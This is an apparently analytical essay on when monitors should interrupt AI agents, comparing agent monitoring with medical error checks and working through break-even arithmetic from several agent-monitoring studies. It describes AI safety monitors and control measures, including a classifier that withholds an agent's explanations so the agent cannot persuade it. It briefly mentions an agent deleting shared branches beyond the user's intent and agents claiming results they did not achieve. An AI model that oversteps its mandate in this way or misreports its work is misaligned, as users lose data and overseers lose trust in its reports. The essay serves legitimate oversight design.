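# When to interrupt an AI agent: evidence from how medicine catches errors

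## Agents, monitors and the clinical checks they resemble

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools and reading the results. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent may work through dozens or even hundreds of steps, such as searching a website, editing a spreadsheet or running a command. An early mistake can affect every later step, so developers attach monitors that check the work and can trigger a correction. The question is whether correction works better during execution or at review afterwards, once we account for the downside of interrupting work that was going well. Hospitals have faced a similar question for decades. A pharmacist can query a prescription before the patient takes the drug, and a second radiologist can look at a scan after the first has judged it.

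### What a monitor reads and what it can do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safety checks in the company's coding agent, describes a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, which can be stored on the programmer's own machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

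Each round of reasoning, action and result is a step. One attempt at the task, from the first step to the last, is a run, and the ordered record of the run is its trajectory. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the trajectory after step *t* as

τ≤t = (o₀, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ))

where o₀ is what the agent has in front of it at the start, and each later triple holds the agent's recorded reasoning, its action and the result that came back. The agent chooses its next action from the goal and this whole record. A warning that someone inserts into the record therefore becomes part of the basis for every later step.

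An agent will not produce the same trajectory twice on the same task. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its runs, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is about 42%, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has achieved. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

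A monitor is a person, rule or model that reads some or all of a trajectory and judges whether something is wrong. The monitor in Claude Code is a classifier, a language model that decides which actions to allow and which to block. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. A monitor that checks one step at a time may find only harmless actions, such as listing branches or writing a pattern. OpenAI pointed out in July 2026 that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

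Duan and colleagues use separate functions to detect an error and to decide whether to act on it. A detector takes the goal and the trajectory so far and returns 1 for an error or 0 for none. If it returns 1, a response policy chooses whether to wait or intervene. An intervention is anything done to a run because of a monitor's output, from a warning message to a full stop. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tests two of the simplest interventions. The first, rollback, restores the state before the agent's last action and lets the agent try again. The second lets the action stand and adds a message warning the agent that it will probably fail.

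A false interruption is an intervention on a run that would have ended well without it. Even a correct alarm can lead to one. In a flight search that Duan and colleagues describe, the agent selected the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field, and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognized the problem at step 5, and by step 8 it had reopened the airline's site to resume the search. A monitor's flag at step 3 would have been correct, but stopping the agent then would have been a false interruption if the run would otherwise have succeeded.

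Nobody can tell from a single run whether an interruption was false, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Vasudev and colleagues therefore run the same tasks with and without the monitor, then count the runs that succeed only with it and the runs that succeed only without it. Runs vary anyway, so these counts are meaningful only over many tasks. The balance between them depends on how often the agent fails when left alone. Above the break-even failure rate, intervening gains more runs than it loses. Some false interruptions do far less harm than a lost run. In Claude Code, a wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry.

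### Four moments for a check

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording and checking what agents do, sorts checks into those before, during and after execution. It helps to divide the last group into checks made before and after someone receives the result, because a reviewer can still hold back a result that nobody has received.

A check before an action takes effect could have saved the branches. Claude Code's classifier evaluates the delete command before it runs, and blocks it because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The clinical counterpart is the pharmacist's review of a drug order. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, which covers hospitals in the United States and Finland, describes pharmacists checking the dose, route and duration of each order against the patient's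 kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines before anyone dispenses the drug. US hospitals may skip this review when a patient is so ill that waiting could do harm, while Claude Code skips the classifier for actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where the user can review the change later.

A check during the run examines the work as it develops. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the agent after a tool has run but before the agent receives the result, and again after the agent has written text but before the system accepts it. The monitor scores how far the current action has drifted from the task's purpose, applies the strictest thresholds to destructive actions, and averages recent scores so that one exploratory step does not trigger an intervention. Such a monitor might have detected that the agent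 was looking at the shared server as soon as the list of branches came back. The hospital equivalents are bedside alarms and on-screen prompts. Laatikainen, Sneck and Turpeinen (2021), in *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, describe computerized systems that search patient records for warning signs and raise alerts in real time. An expert still has to assess each alert and decide how to respond.

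The third possibility is to wait until the agent has finished and check the result before releasing it. The monitor in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) collects the trajectory while the agent works, holds back the final reply, and then releases or blocks it. *AgentDoG 1.5* favors this position partly for a practical reason, which is that a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls and checking each one would slow the agent noticeably. Checking at the end also gives the monitor the full sequence, including failures that emerge only across several calls. Medicine's equivalent is a second reading before a report goes out, as in double reading, where two readers each judge the same case.

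A check at the end is closest to a second reading in radiology when the agent's product is a document, an answer or a proposed code change that waits for approval. A radiologist's report changes nothing until somebody issues it, whereas an agent with access to a shared server puts part of its work into effect with every action. If the agent has already deleted branches, blocking its final message does not restore them. *AgentDoG 1.5* accordingly limits its main evaluation to harms that blocking the final reply could still prevent.

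The last kind of check is review after release. The trade publication IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that OpenAI checks its internal coding agents this way, using a model that reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's tool use and internal reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. Such a review can lead to a repair or a change that prevents the next failure, but it cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Clinical audit and incident reporting have the same limitation. Laatikainen and colleagues note that incident reports allow only retrospective analysis, and that staff file far fewer reports than there are incidents.

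### Four measures of a check's accuracy

Medicine's standard terms for how well a check performs apply unchanged to monitors. For example, a hypothetical monitor might read 1,000 finished runs, 20 of which contain an error.

| | Run contains an error | Run is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the run | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Monitor does not flag it | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

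The base rate is the share of checked cases that contain an error, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of errors that the monitor flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that contain an error, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flags are therefore wrong, despite the monitor's high sensitivity and low false-positive rate.

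The reason is that sound runs vastly outnumber faulty ones, so a small share of them is still a large number. In symbols,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If the same monitor worked on an agent that erred in 20% of its runs, the positive predictive value would rise to about 82%. *Disease Prevalence Matters*, an article on coronavirus testing, shows the same effect with an antigen test. Only 7.1% of the test's positive results are correct where 0.1% of people carry the virus, compared with 43.7% where 1% carry it.

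*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a much cruder test, a blood measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men who had biopsies. At the chosen cutoff, it flagged 98% of the men with clinically significant cancer, but also 84% of the men without it. Its positive predictive value was still 26%, almost the same as the invented monitor's, because 23% of the men had clinically significant cancer. A designer who knows only that a quarter of a monitor's flags are right therefore cannot tell whether it is a careful monitor on a reliable agent or a poor monitor on an unreliable one.

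With a stricter cutoff, the blood test still flagged 43% of the healthy men, down from 84%, and its sensitivity fell to 72%.

A monitor's error rates also depend on whether a case is a single action or a whole run. For example, if a monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound actions and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 39% chance of raising at least one false flag over a run of 50 sound actions.

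### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Clinical checks look for errors that are uncommon but not negligible. Laatikainen and colleagues put the share of prescriptions with an error at about 7%, so a pharmacist, like the monitor of a fairly reliable agent, mostly reviews sound work. False alarms do damage in both settings. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, an experiment in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, significantly more nurses made medication errors when interrupted than when not. Hospitals also have long experience of alarm fatigue, the slower or weaker response that follows many alarms that needed no action. Medical researchers have often measured what happened to the patients, whereas a study of software might measure only how many flags were correct. Those patient measurements have gaps, since according to Laatikainen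 and colleagues only about 3–10% of medication-related adverse events ever become known.

The comparison with medicine is weaker for what happens after a mistake. A team can often rerun an agent from the beginning or roll it back one step, which a clinician can't do with a course of treatment, so correcting an agent's mistake late does less harm. Rerunning agents also produces better evidence, because researchers can give an agent the same task with and without a monitor, while a medical trial has to compare different patients. But these advantages apply only to reversible actions, so medicine is still the better model for an agent that sends money. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes payments, deleted records and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.

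As in medicine, fatigue affects the people who respond to a monitor. A software monitor doesn't tire, though it may repeat the same mistake a thousand times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands, one of which the organizers had swapped for a dangerous one. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Still, anyone who has worked among hospital alarms would expect the decline.

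The biggest difference may be how the recipient responds to a correction. A physician who thinks an alert is mistaken can dismiss it and carry on. An agent can't keep a warning separate from its work, because the warning enters the record from which the model produces its next action. Vasudev and colleagues found that some agents take in a correction with little side effect, while the same correction leads others away from reasoning that had been sound. A designer can't learn from clinical studies which kind of agent they have.

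## Deciding whether interrupting helps at all

A designer can compare an agent's runs with and without a monitor to find out how the agent responds to correction. Each task falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A (still fails) | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disrupted) | D (still succeeds) |

With N tasks in all, the agent alone fails on A + C of them, so its failure rate is p = (A + C)/N. The recovery rate, r = C/(A + C), is the share of those failures that become successes when the monitor may intervene. The disruption rate, d = B/(B + D), is the share of successes that become failures. The monitor gains C runs and loses B. Since C equals p × r × N and B equals (1 − p) × d × N,

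change in success rate = p r − (1 − p) d

This is positive when

p > d/(r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. With a reliable agent, a monitor has few failures to rescue and many good runs to spoil, so the same r and d can help an unreliable agent but hurt a reliable one. If r and d are equal, intervening helps only when the agent fails more than half the time, and if d is twice r, that threshold rises to two-thirds. A monitor that rescues some runs and never spoils one helps at any failure rate above zero.

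### An accurate monitor that made agents worse

In February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues set out this arithmetic and reported experiments in which an accurate monitor mostly did harm. Their monitor, which they call a critic, is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, labeling each step by whether the run eventually succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of giving a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

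The critic scored the agent's actions during the run. When it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, it triggered either a rollback of the latest action or a warning message, up to three times per run. The researchers tested four versions of the monitor, pairing each intervention with either the critic's raw probabilities or calibrated ones, which were rescaled to match observed failure rates more closely.

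They tested agents built on three language models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The tasks were 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining several facts; 30 GAIA tasks, which test general assistants and include web browsing and tool use; and 202 ALFWorld tasks, which simulate household chores. The table gives success rates for each agent alone and for the best and worst of the four versions.

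| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
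| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version beat the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The largest loss was 34.5 points, for MiniMax on GAIA, and the largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld. That gain is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but it is smaller than the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect, so I would trust its direction more than its size. With only 30 tasks, GAIA could reliably show only changes of 12 points or more, so the smaller losses there may be due to chance, but MiniMax's losses are far too large for chance to explain.

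### Why the critic's accuracy did not help

Every disruption Vasudev and colleagues found came from interrupting the agent at step 0 or 1, in a run where it would have succeeded almost at once on its own. In one run, the agent had to name the star of "Roseanne" who appears in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened at step 0 and the agent started searching instead. The critic then flagged the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

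AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks failures above successes. It doesn't determine how many good runs fall above the cutoff. In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA questions with Qwen, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 questions, although the agent alone would have failed only 42.

Moving the cutoff did not solve the problem. The researchers tried six settings between 40% and 90% for Qwen on HotPotQA. The best, 70%, gave a success rate of 54%, below the 57% Qwen achieved alone. The results showed no clear pattern across settings, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences. A critic with 14 billion parameters was no better at predicting failure. More specific explanations did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote one to replace the generic warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

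The strongest evidence against the critic is that random interruption worked almost as well. Qwen succeeded in 51% of runs with the critic at its usual cutoff, and in 49% when it was rolled back equally often at random moments. Random rollbacks at half of all steps lowered the success rate to 41.7%. When the critic could intervene only after step 5, the success rate was 53%, about the same as with the best cutoff. On ALFWorld, however, the same rule removed the benefit. Qwen succeeded in 4.3% of runs with late rollbacks, compared with 5.8% alone and 6.9% to 7.9% with rollbacks allowed at any step.

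*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), a review of experiments that swap one part of an agent system for another, reports a similar result. One test moved a monitor's warnings to other points in the run but kept their number the same. The original timing was better by 0.88 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.39 to 6.14. The interval is wide enough that timing could have a modest benefit, but the test shows no sign of a large one. The monitor's benefit came from the recovery information it supplied.

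A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 did little better than random timing, and part of the reason may be that it had learned which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk to every run of the easy task and a 90% risk to every run of the hard one gets an AUROC of 0.90 without looking at any of the runs, but it can't tell which attempt at the easy task will fail.

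Across 80,036 coding runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared failed and successful attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors that read the opening steps scored only about 0.50 to 0.55. In their simulations, stopping bad runs early to save computation became worthwhile at about 0.84 to 0.93 on this stricter measure. They did not test Vasudev's critic, so the explanation is a guess in that case. Knowing that a task is hard helps in deciding where to spend effort, but it is a poor reason to overturn an answer that may be right.

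### Perfect intervention against a second attempt

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated how much rollback could achieve on HotPotQA if the critic never made a mistake and intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. They compared this with letting the agent finish two separate runs and always picking the better one.

| Agent | Alone | Perfect intervention | Perfect choice between two finished runs |
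|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

With perfect detection d is zero, so the gain is p r. Qwen fails 43% of the time and gains 7.7 points, which implies that rollback rescues about 18% of its failures. With the real critic Qwen scored 54.7%, 10 points lower than with perfect detection, so the critic must have spoiled 10 of every 57 good runs, or about 18%. The break-even failure rate is therefore 49%, a little above Qwen's actual 43%. For GLM, the break-even rate is 36% and the actual rate is 30%. Rollback rescues about 11% of MiniMax's failures and spoils about 46% of its successes, so MiniMax would have to fail 81% of the time before the critic helped, and it fails 36% of the time.

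These break-even rates do not carry over from one kind of task to another. Qwen fails 81% of GAIA tasks, well above the 49% break-even rate from HotPotQA, but every version of the monitor lowered its GAIA score.

The second attempt beats perfect intervention for all three agents. For Qwen, a fresh run succeeded on 11 of every 100 questions where the other run had failed, while rollback fixed fewer than 8. A fresh run does not carry over the earlier confusion. This is why Vasudev and colleagues recommend choosing between finished runs whenever d is larger than r.

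Neither ceiling is attainable, though. The second attempt requires a whole extra run and someone to recognize the better result. When the researchers used the critic's scores to choose between a successful and a failed run, they picked the successful one on 7 of 11 questions for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are too small to show much except that the critic is far from perfect. Running a task twice also suits only reversible work, since two attempts at a bank transfer may send the money twice.

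### A pilot on household tasks

Because r and d depend on both the agent and the task, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning a monitor on. In their own pilot, on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time. The monitor turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures.

break-even failure rate = 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%

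expected change = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 points

The monitor spoils more than half of the good runs but still helps overall, because there are so few good runs. The pilot results supported using it, since 89% is above 82%. In the full set of 202 tasks, all four versions raised Qwen's success rate, by 1.1 to 2.8 points.

The pilot was much less reliable for predicting the size of the gain. Qwen failed 94% of the tasks in the full set, and at that failure rate the pilot's r and d would predict an improvement of about 8 points. This may be partly because an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six tasks in 50, too few to estimate d precisely.

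Ordinary variation between runs also distorts r and d. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a 2026 study of errors in tool use, found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed on about 15% of labels, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Even if a monitor never does anything, some tasks will fail in one run and succeed in the next, and about as many will do the reverse. The change in success rate will be close to zero, but r and d will not be. If B equals C, the formula gives a break-even rate equal to the agent's failure rate.

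A break-even rate close to the failure rate is weak evidence for or against interrupting. That applies to the ALFWorld pilot (82% and 89%) and to Qwen and GLM on HotPotQA, but not to MiniMax, whose rates of 81% and 36% are far apart. To see how much results vary by chance, a designer can run the agent twice without the monitor and count the tasks that succeed in one run and fail in the other.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

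Physicians face the same calculation when they have to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the rule in the 1970s. Treatment benefits a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not. If P is the probability of disease, treatment does more good than harm on average when P × benefit is greater than (1 − P) × harm, or

P > harm/(harm + benefit)

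This is the break-even formula with r as the benefit and d as the harm. For example, if a drug does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, a physician should prescribe it once the probability of disease passes 10%.

Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of a diagnostic test and derives two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the physician should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result could change the decision. A monitor is a test in this sense. If an agent is so reliable that even its flagged runs usually end well, the designer should leave those runs alone, so there is little point in flagging them.

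The clinical rule applies to one patient, while the break-even rate in Vasudev's experiments applies to a whole policy of monitoring, and the two are easy to confuse. The earlier hypothetical monitor flags 90% of failing runs and 5% of sound ones. Suppose that intervening rescues 20% of the failing runs it flags but spoils 40% of the sound runs it flags. Then r, the share of all failing runs rescued, is 0.90 × 0.20 = 18%, and d, the share of all sound runs spoiled, is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. The policy therefore breaks even when the agent fails 10% of the time. For a single flagged run, the threshold is 0.40/(0.20 + 0.40), or a 67% chance of failure.

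The overall failure rate should be compared with the 10% threshold, and a flagged run's chance of failure with the 67% threshold. The monitor passes both tests when the agent fails in 20% of its runs, since about 82% of the flags are then correct. It fails both when the agent fails in only 2% of its runs, since only about 27% of the flags are correct. Swapping the thresholds would give the wrong answer in both cases. Comparing the 20% overall failure rate with the 67% threshold would rule out a useful monitor, and comparing a flagged run's 27% chance of failure with the 10% threshold would approve a harmful interruption.

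Some flags are not worth acting on, even when the average flag is. Agents correct many of their own errors, as Duan and colleagues found, and some other runs are beyond help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The risk score could not separate these two groups because it predicts what happens if the agent continues and doesn't account for what the expert could do.

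Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of monitor to predict how well a handover would turn out. This reduced the average shortfall from the best available choice by about four-fifths. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over from a weaker agent, a controller trained on handover results handed over in 35% of runs and had a 45% success rate. A controller that responded to the risk of failure handed over in 48% of runs but had a 37% success rate.

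### When one failure matters more than a lost run

So far a rescued run and a spoiled run have counted equally. If averting one failure is worth w spoiled runs, intervening pays when w p r is greater than (1 − p) d, and the break-even failure rate becomes

d/(w r + d)

With the pilot's r of 12% and d of 56%, and w set at 20, the break-even failure rate is 0.56/(2.4 + 0.56), or about 19%. The same monitor that was worth using only with an agent that failed about 82% of the time is now worth using with one that fails in one run out of five.

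This is the main reason to judge safety monitors and quality monitors by different standards. If a quality monitor spoils a shopping agent's run, the customer doesn't get the right product, just as when the agent fails by itself, so w is close to 1. But an agent that deletes a company's records does much more harm than one that fails to finish a task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) accepts that a monitor may be worth having even if it lowers task success, because it prevents unsafe actions. In its experiments, simple rules that checked actions before they took effect could also raise success, by blocking changes to data that would have made the task impossible to complete.

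For a safety monitor, p is the share of runs that would do harm, and r is the share of those runs that the monitor makes harmless, whether or not the agent then finishes the task. Stopping the agent completely can therefore give a high r without rescuing any tasks.

Even when the stakes are high, false interruptions can outweigh the harm a monitor prevents, because serious harm is usually rare. If one run in 1,000 would do harm, a monitor with the pilot's r and d would be worthwhile only if preventing that harm were worth about 4,700 spoiled runs. For a monitor that stopped 90% of harmful runs and spoiled 0.5% of the others, the figure would be only about six spoiled runs.

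A designer may also have reason to give harm more weight than rescue, for instance when users will abandon a product that ruins work they could see was going well. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives possible harm twice the weight of possible rescue in its policy for interrupting agents. That weighting would raise the ALFWorld pilot's break-even failure rate from 82% to 90%, so its actual failure rate of 89% would no longer justify the monitor.

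### Monitors that spoil fewer runs

Later experiments in 2026 confirm that interruptions can do damage, but offer more hope of avoiding it. Xiao and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld and split each run into two branches from the same point, one where the agent carried on and one where it took an extra look at its surroundings. Over 106 tasks, the extra look rescued 2 runs and spoiled 6 when the agent's information was correct, even though it contained no criticism. When the researchers had replaced the agent's latest observation with an outdated one, the extra look rescued 17 runs and spoiled 10.

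They then trained a policy to estimate the chance of success with and without the extra look, and to intervene only when the comparison was favorable. In 300 test runs, it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling 2. Its r was about 12%, the same as in Vasudev's ALFWorld pilot. By leaving good runs alone, it kept d to about 1%, compared with 56% in the pilot, which lowers the break-even failure rate to about 7%. However, the researchers had planted a faulty observation in three-quarters of these runs, and a real agent may encounter far fewer.

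Some errors can be detected with few false alarms. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used fixed rules that recalculate an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned and confirm that it made every required call. When a check failed, the system rolled the agent back to the last step at which it had gathered facts and told it which check had failed. Over 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%. The system rescued 25 runs and spoiled none. To measure the effect of luck, Dubey also tried rolling the agent back and retrying without a message, which rescued 16% of the failures, compared with 45% when the agent learned which check it had failed. The result depends on tasks whose answers a program can recompute, which excludes most writing and much research.

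The broadest positive result comes from *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system that detects invalid actions, loops and unsupported reasoning, and offers advice drawn from earlier recoveries. The researchers took 200 points at which Sentry was about to give advice and continued the run from each point both with and without it. The run with advice scored higher in 74 cases, the same in 101 and lower in 25. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the full system raised the agent's average score from 0.170 to 0.468. When the researchers removed the step that checks whether an intervention is needed, the average fell to 0.136, lower than the agent scored without Sentry.

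This result contradicts any claim that interrupting agents generally fails, but it fits the formula. The agent was already doing badly, so interruptions had a lot of room to help. Correcting an agent immediately after it issues an invalid command also carries little risk, because the command would not have worked.

The large losses Vasudev reported may not be typical of all monitors, because the critic was small, its training data came from two benchmarks, and its interventions were blunt. Gentler or more specific interventions may spoil fewer runs. The wider evidence is also weaker than the number of papers suggests. Zhang and Chang examined 33 comparisons in which agents actually carried out the tasks, and only 14 included a measure of uncertainty for the difference.

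The studies are also limited by the agents they tested. Those in Vasudev's study succeeded on fewer than one in six ALFWorld tasks, and the later studies relied mainly on small models. A stronger agent fails less often, so its failure rate is less likely to exceed the break-even rate, and its failures may be harder to predict. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictions of which attempt would fail became less accurate as the models became more capable, and for the two strongest they were no better than chance. A stronger agent might also make better use of a correction, which would raise r, or ignore a mistaken one, which would lower d. None of these teams measured these effects on the most capable agents now available, so a designer who uses one will have to run the pilot.

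## Choosing where in the run to check

A pilot measures a monitor's r and d at one position in the run, and moving the check changes both. The best position depends on whether anyone can undo the agent's next action, how far a mistake would spread through later steps, and how much evidence has accumulated by the time of the check.

A hypothetical agent converts a company's customer records to a new format. It writes a conversion script at step 5, tries it on a copy, overwrites the live records at step 20 and finishes at step 30. The script contains a mistake that would corrupt the records. A check helps only if it detects the mistake while there is still harm to avoid, so the share of harm it prevents is the product of the two middle columns.

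| Position of the check | Chance of detecting the mistake | Harm still avoidable | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 5, when the script is written | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Before step 20, when the agent overwrites the records | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| After step 30, when the run is over | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

Evidence builds up gradually, but the avoidable harm drops abruptly at the overwrite in step 20, so the best time to check is just before it. With a good backup, 90% of the harm might still be avoidable at the end, and the final check would become the best of the three, preventing about 86% of the harm.

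When an error spreads into later work, it is better to check earlier. Suppose the agent builds a dozen other scripts on the faulty one between steps 5 and 20, and redoing them is a large part of the harm. If only 60% of the harm is still avoidable just before the overwrite, a check at that point prevents 48% of the harm, slightly less than a check at step 5.

Checking fewer actions also means fewer false interruptions. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound actions, then in a run of 50 actions, checking only the three that can't be undone cuts the chance of at least one false flag from about 39% to about 3%.

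### Where hospitals intercept drug errors

Several people handle a drug between the physician's order and the patient, so researchers can count how many errors from each stage someone catches in time. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) did this in 11 units of two Boston hospitals. For six months, nurse investigators visited the units at least daily, asked staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. They found 264 preventable events, in which errors injured a patient or could have, and the research team traced these to 334 separate errors.

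| Stage of the error | Errors | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's order | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Transcription of the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Dispensing by the pharmacy | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Administration by a nurse | 126 | 2 | 2% |

The companion paper by Bates and colleagues, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), reports almost the same contrast. In that study, 48% of ordering errors were intercepted, compared with none of the administration errors.

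The kind of mistake doesn't explain the gap. Among wrong doses alone, staff intercepted 35 of the 50 that began with the order but only 2 of the 34 that began with the nurse. The counting method explains little of the gap. When a physician ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the team recorded an error at ordering, at dispensing and at administration, because each person had a chance to stop it. This added administration errors that by definition nobody intercepted. But only 55 events involved more than one stage, and excluding all of them from the administration count would raise that stage's interception rate to only about 3%.

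The table sorts errors by where they arose, not where they were caught, so these figures don't by themselves make a case for checking early. Nurses, who handle the drug last, made 86% of all interceptions. They caught 55 of the 63 faulty orders, and pharmacists caught the other eight. Errors in orders were caught relatively often because other people still had to handle the order, whereas nobody came after the nurse to catch a slip at the bedside.

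An agent is often in the nurse's position at every step. If it decides on a payment, fills in the form and submits it, no one else handles the payment between those steps, so the designer has to add the check that a hospital gets by dividing the work among several people.

*Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* (Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman, 2020), a more recent study from Sweden, similarly found that 58.8% of reported prescribing errors never reached the patient, compared with 14.2% of administration errors. Staff chose which errors to report, so these percentages probably reflect reporting habits as well as how often errors were caught.

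*Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events* reports the opposite pattern among children admitted to an Ethiopian hospital. Staff intercepted only 20 of 235 ordering errors (8.5%), but 8 of 12 transcription errors and 15 of 21 dispensing errors. The transcription and dispensing counts are small, but the ordering figure suggests that extra steps between an error and the patient offer little protection unless somebody at those steps questions the order.

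### What the check compares the work with

Errors with cancer drugs show why a check in the right place can still miss the worst mistakes. In *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs*, Fyhr and Akselsson (2012) reviewed 60 errors that Swedish hospitals, pharmacies and patients' relatives had reported to national authorities over 13 years. Staff give these cell-killing drugs by injection or infusion, and a useful dose is close to a lethal one.

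Twenty-five errors began when a doctor prescribed the drug or transcribed the order, and all of them reached the patient. Another 25 began in the pharmacy. Nurses stopped eight of those before treatment, pharmacists stopped four during treatment, and the other 13 were not stopped. Nurses prepared the wrong drug or dose in five cases and treated the wrong patient in another five. Eight of these ten errors reached a patient.

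Nurses in Sweden have to compare the pharmacy's label with the doctor's prescription, which is how they caught five of the eight pharmacy errors they stopped. They caught the other three because the liquid contained solid particles or was the wrong color. These checks are good for finding a preparation that differs from the order, but they can't reveal that the order itself is wrong, since the label on a correctly prepared overdose matches the prescription. All six errors that may have contributed to a death began at the prescribing stage.

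A monitor that compares an agent's actions with the agent's own plan has the same limitation. It can detect a departure from the plan, but it needs the user's request or some independent fact about the task to detect a bad plan.

We can't tell from the Swedish figures how often faulty prescriptions get through, because the national system mainly collects serious cases. Fyhr and Akselsson suspect that staff also stop wrong prescriptions without reporting them to that system. In an American review they cite, nurses and pharmacists intercepted a wrongly ordered drug in 5 of 40 cases.

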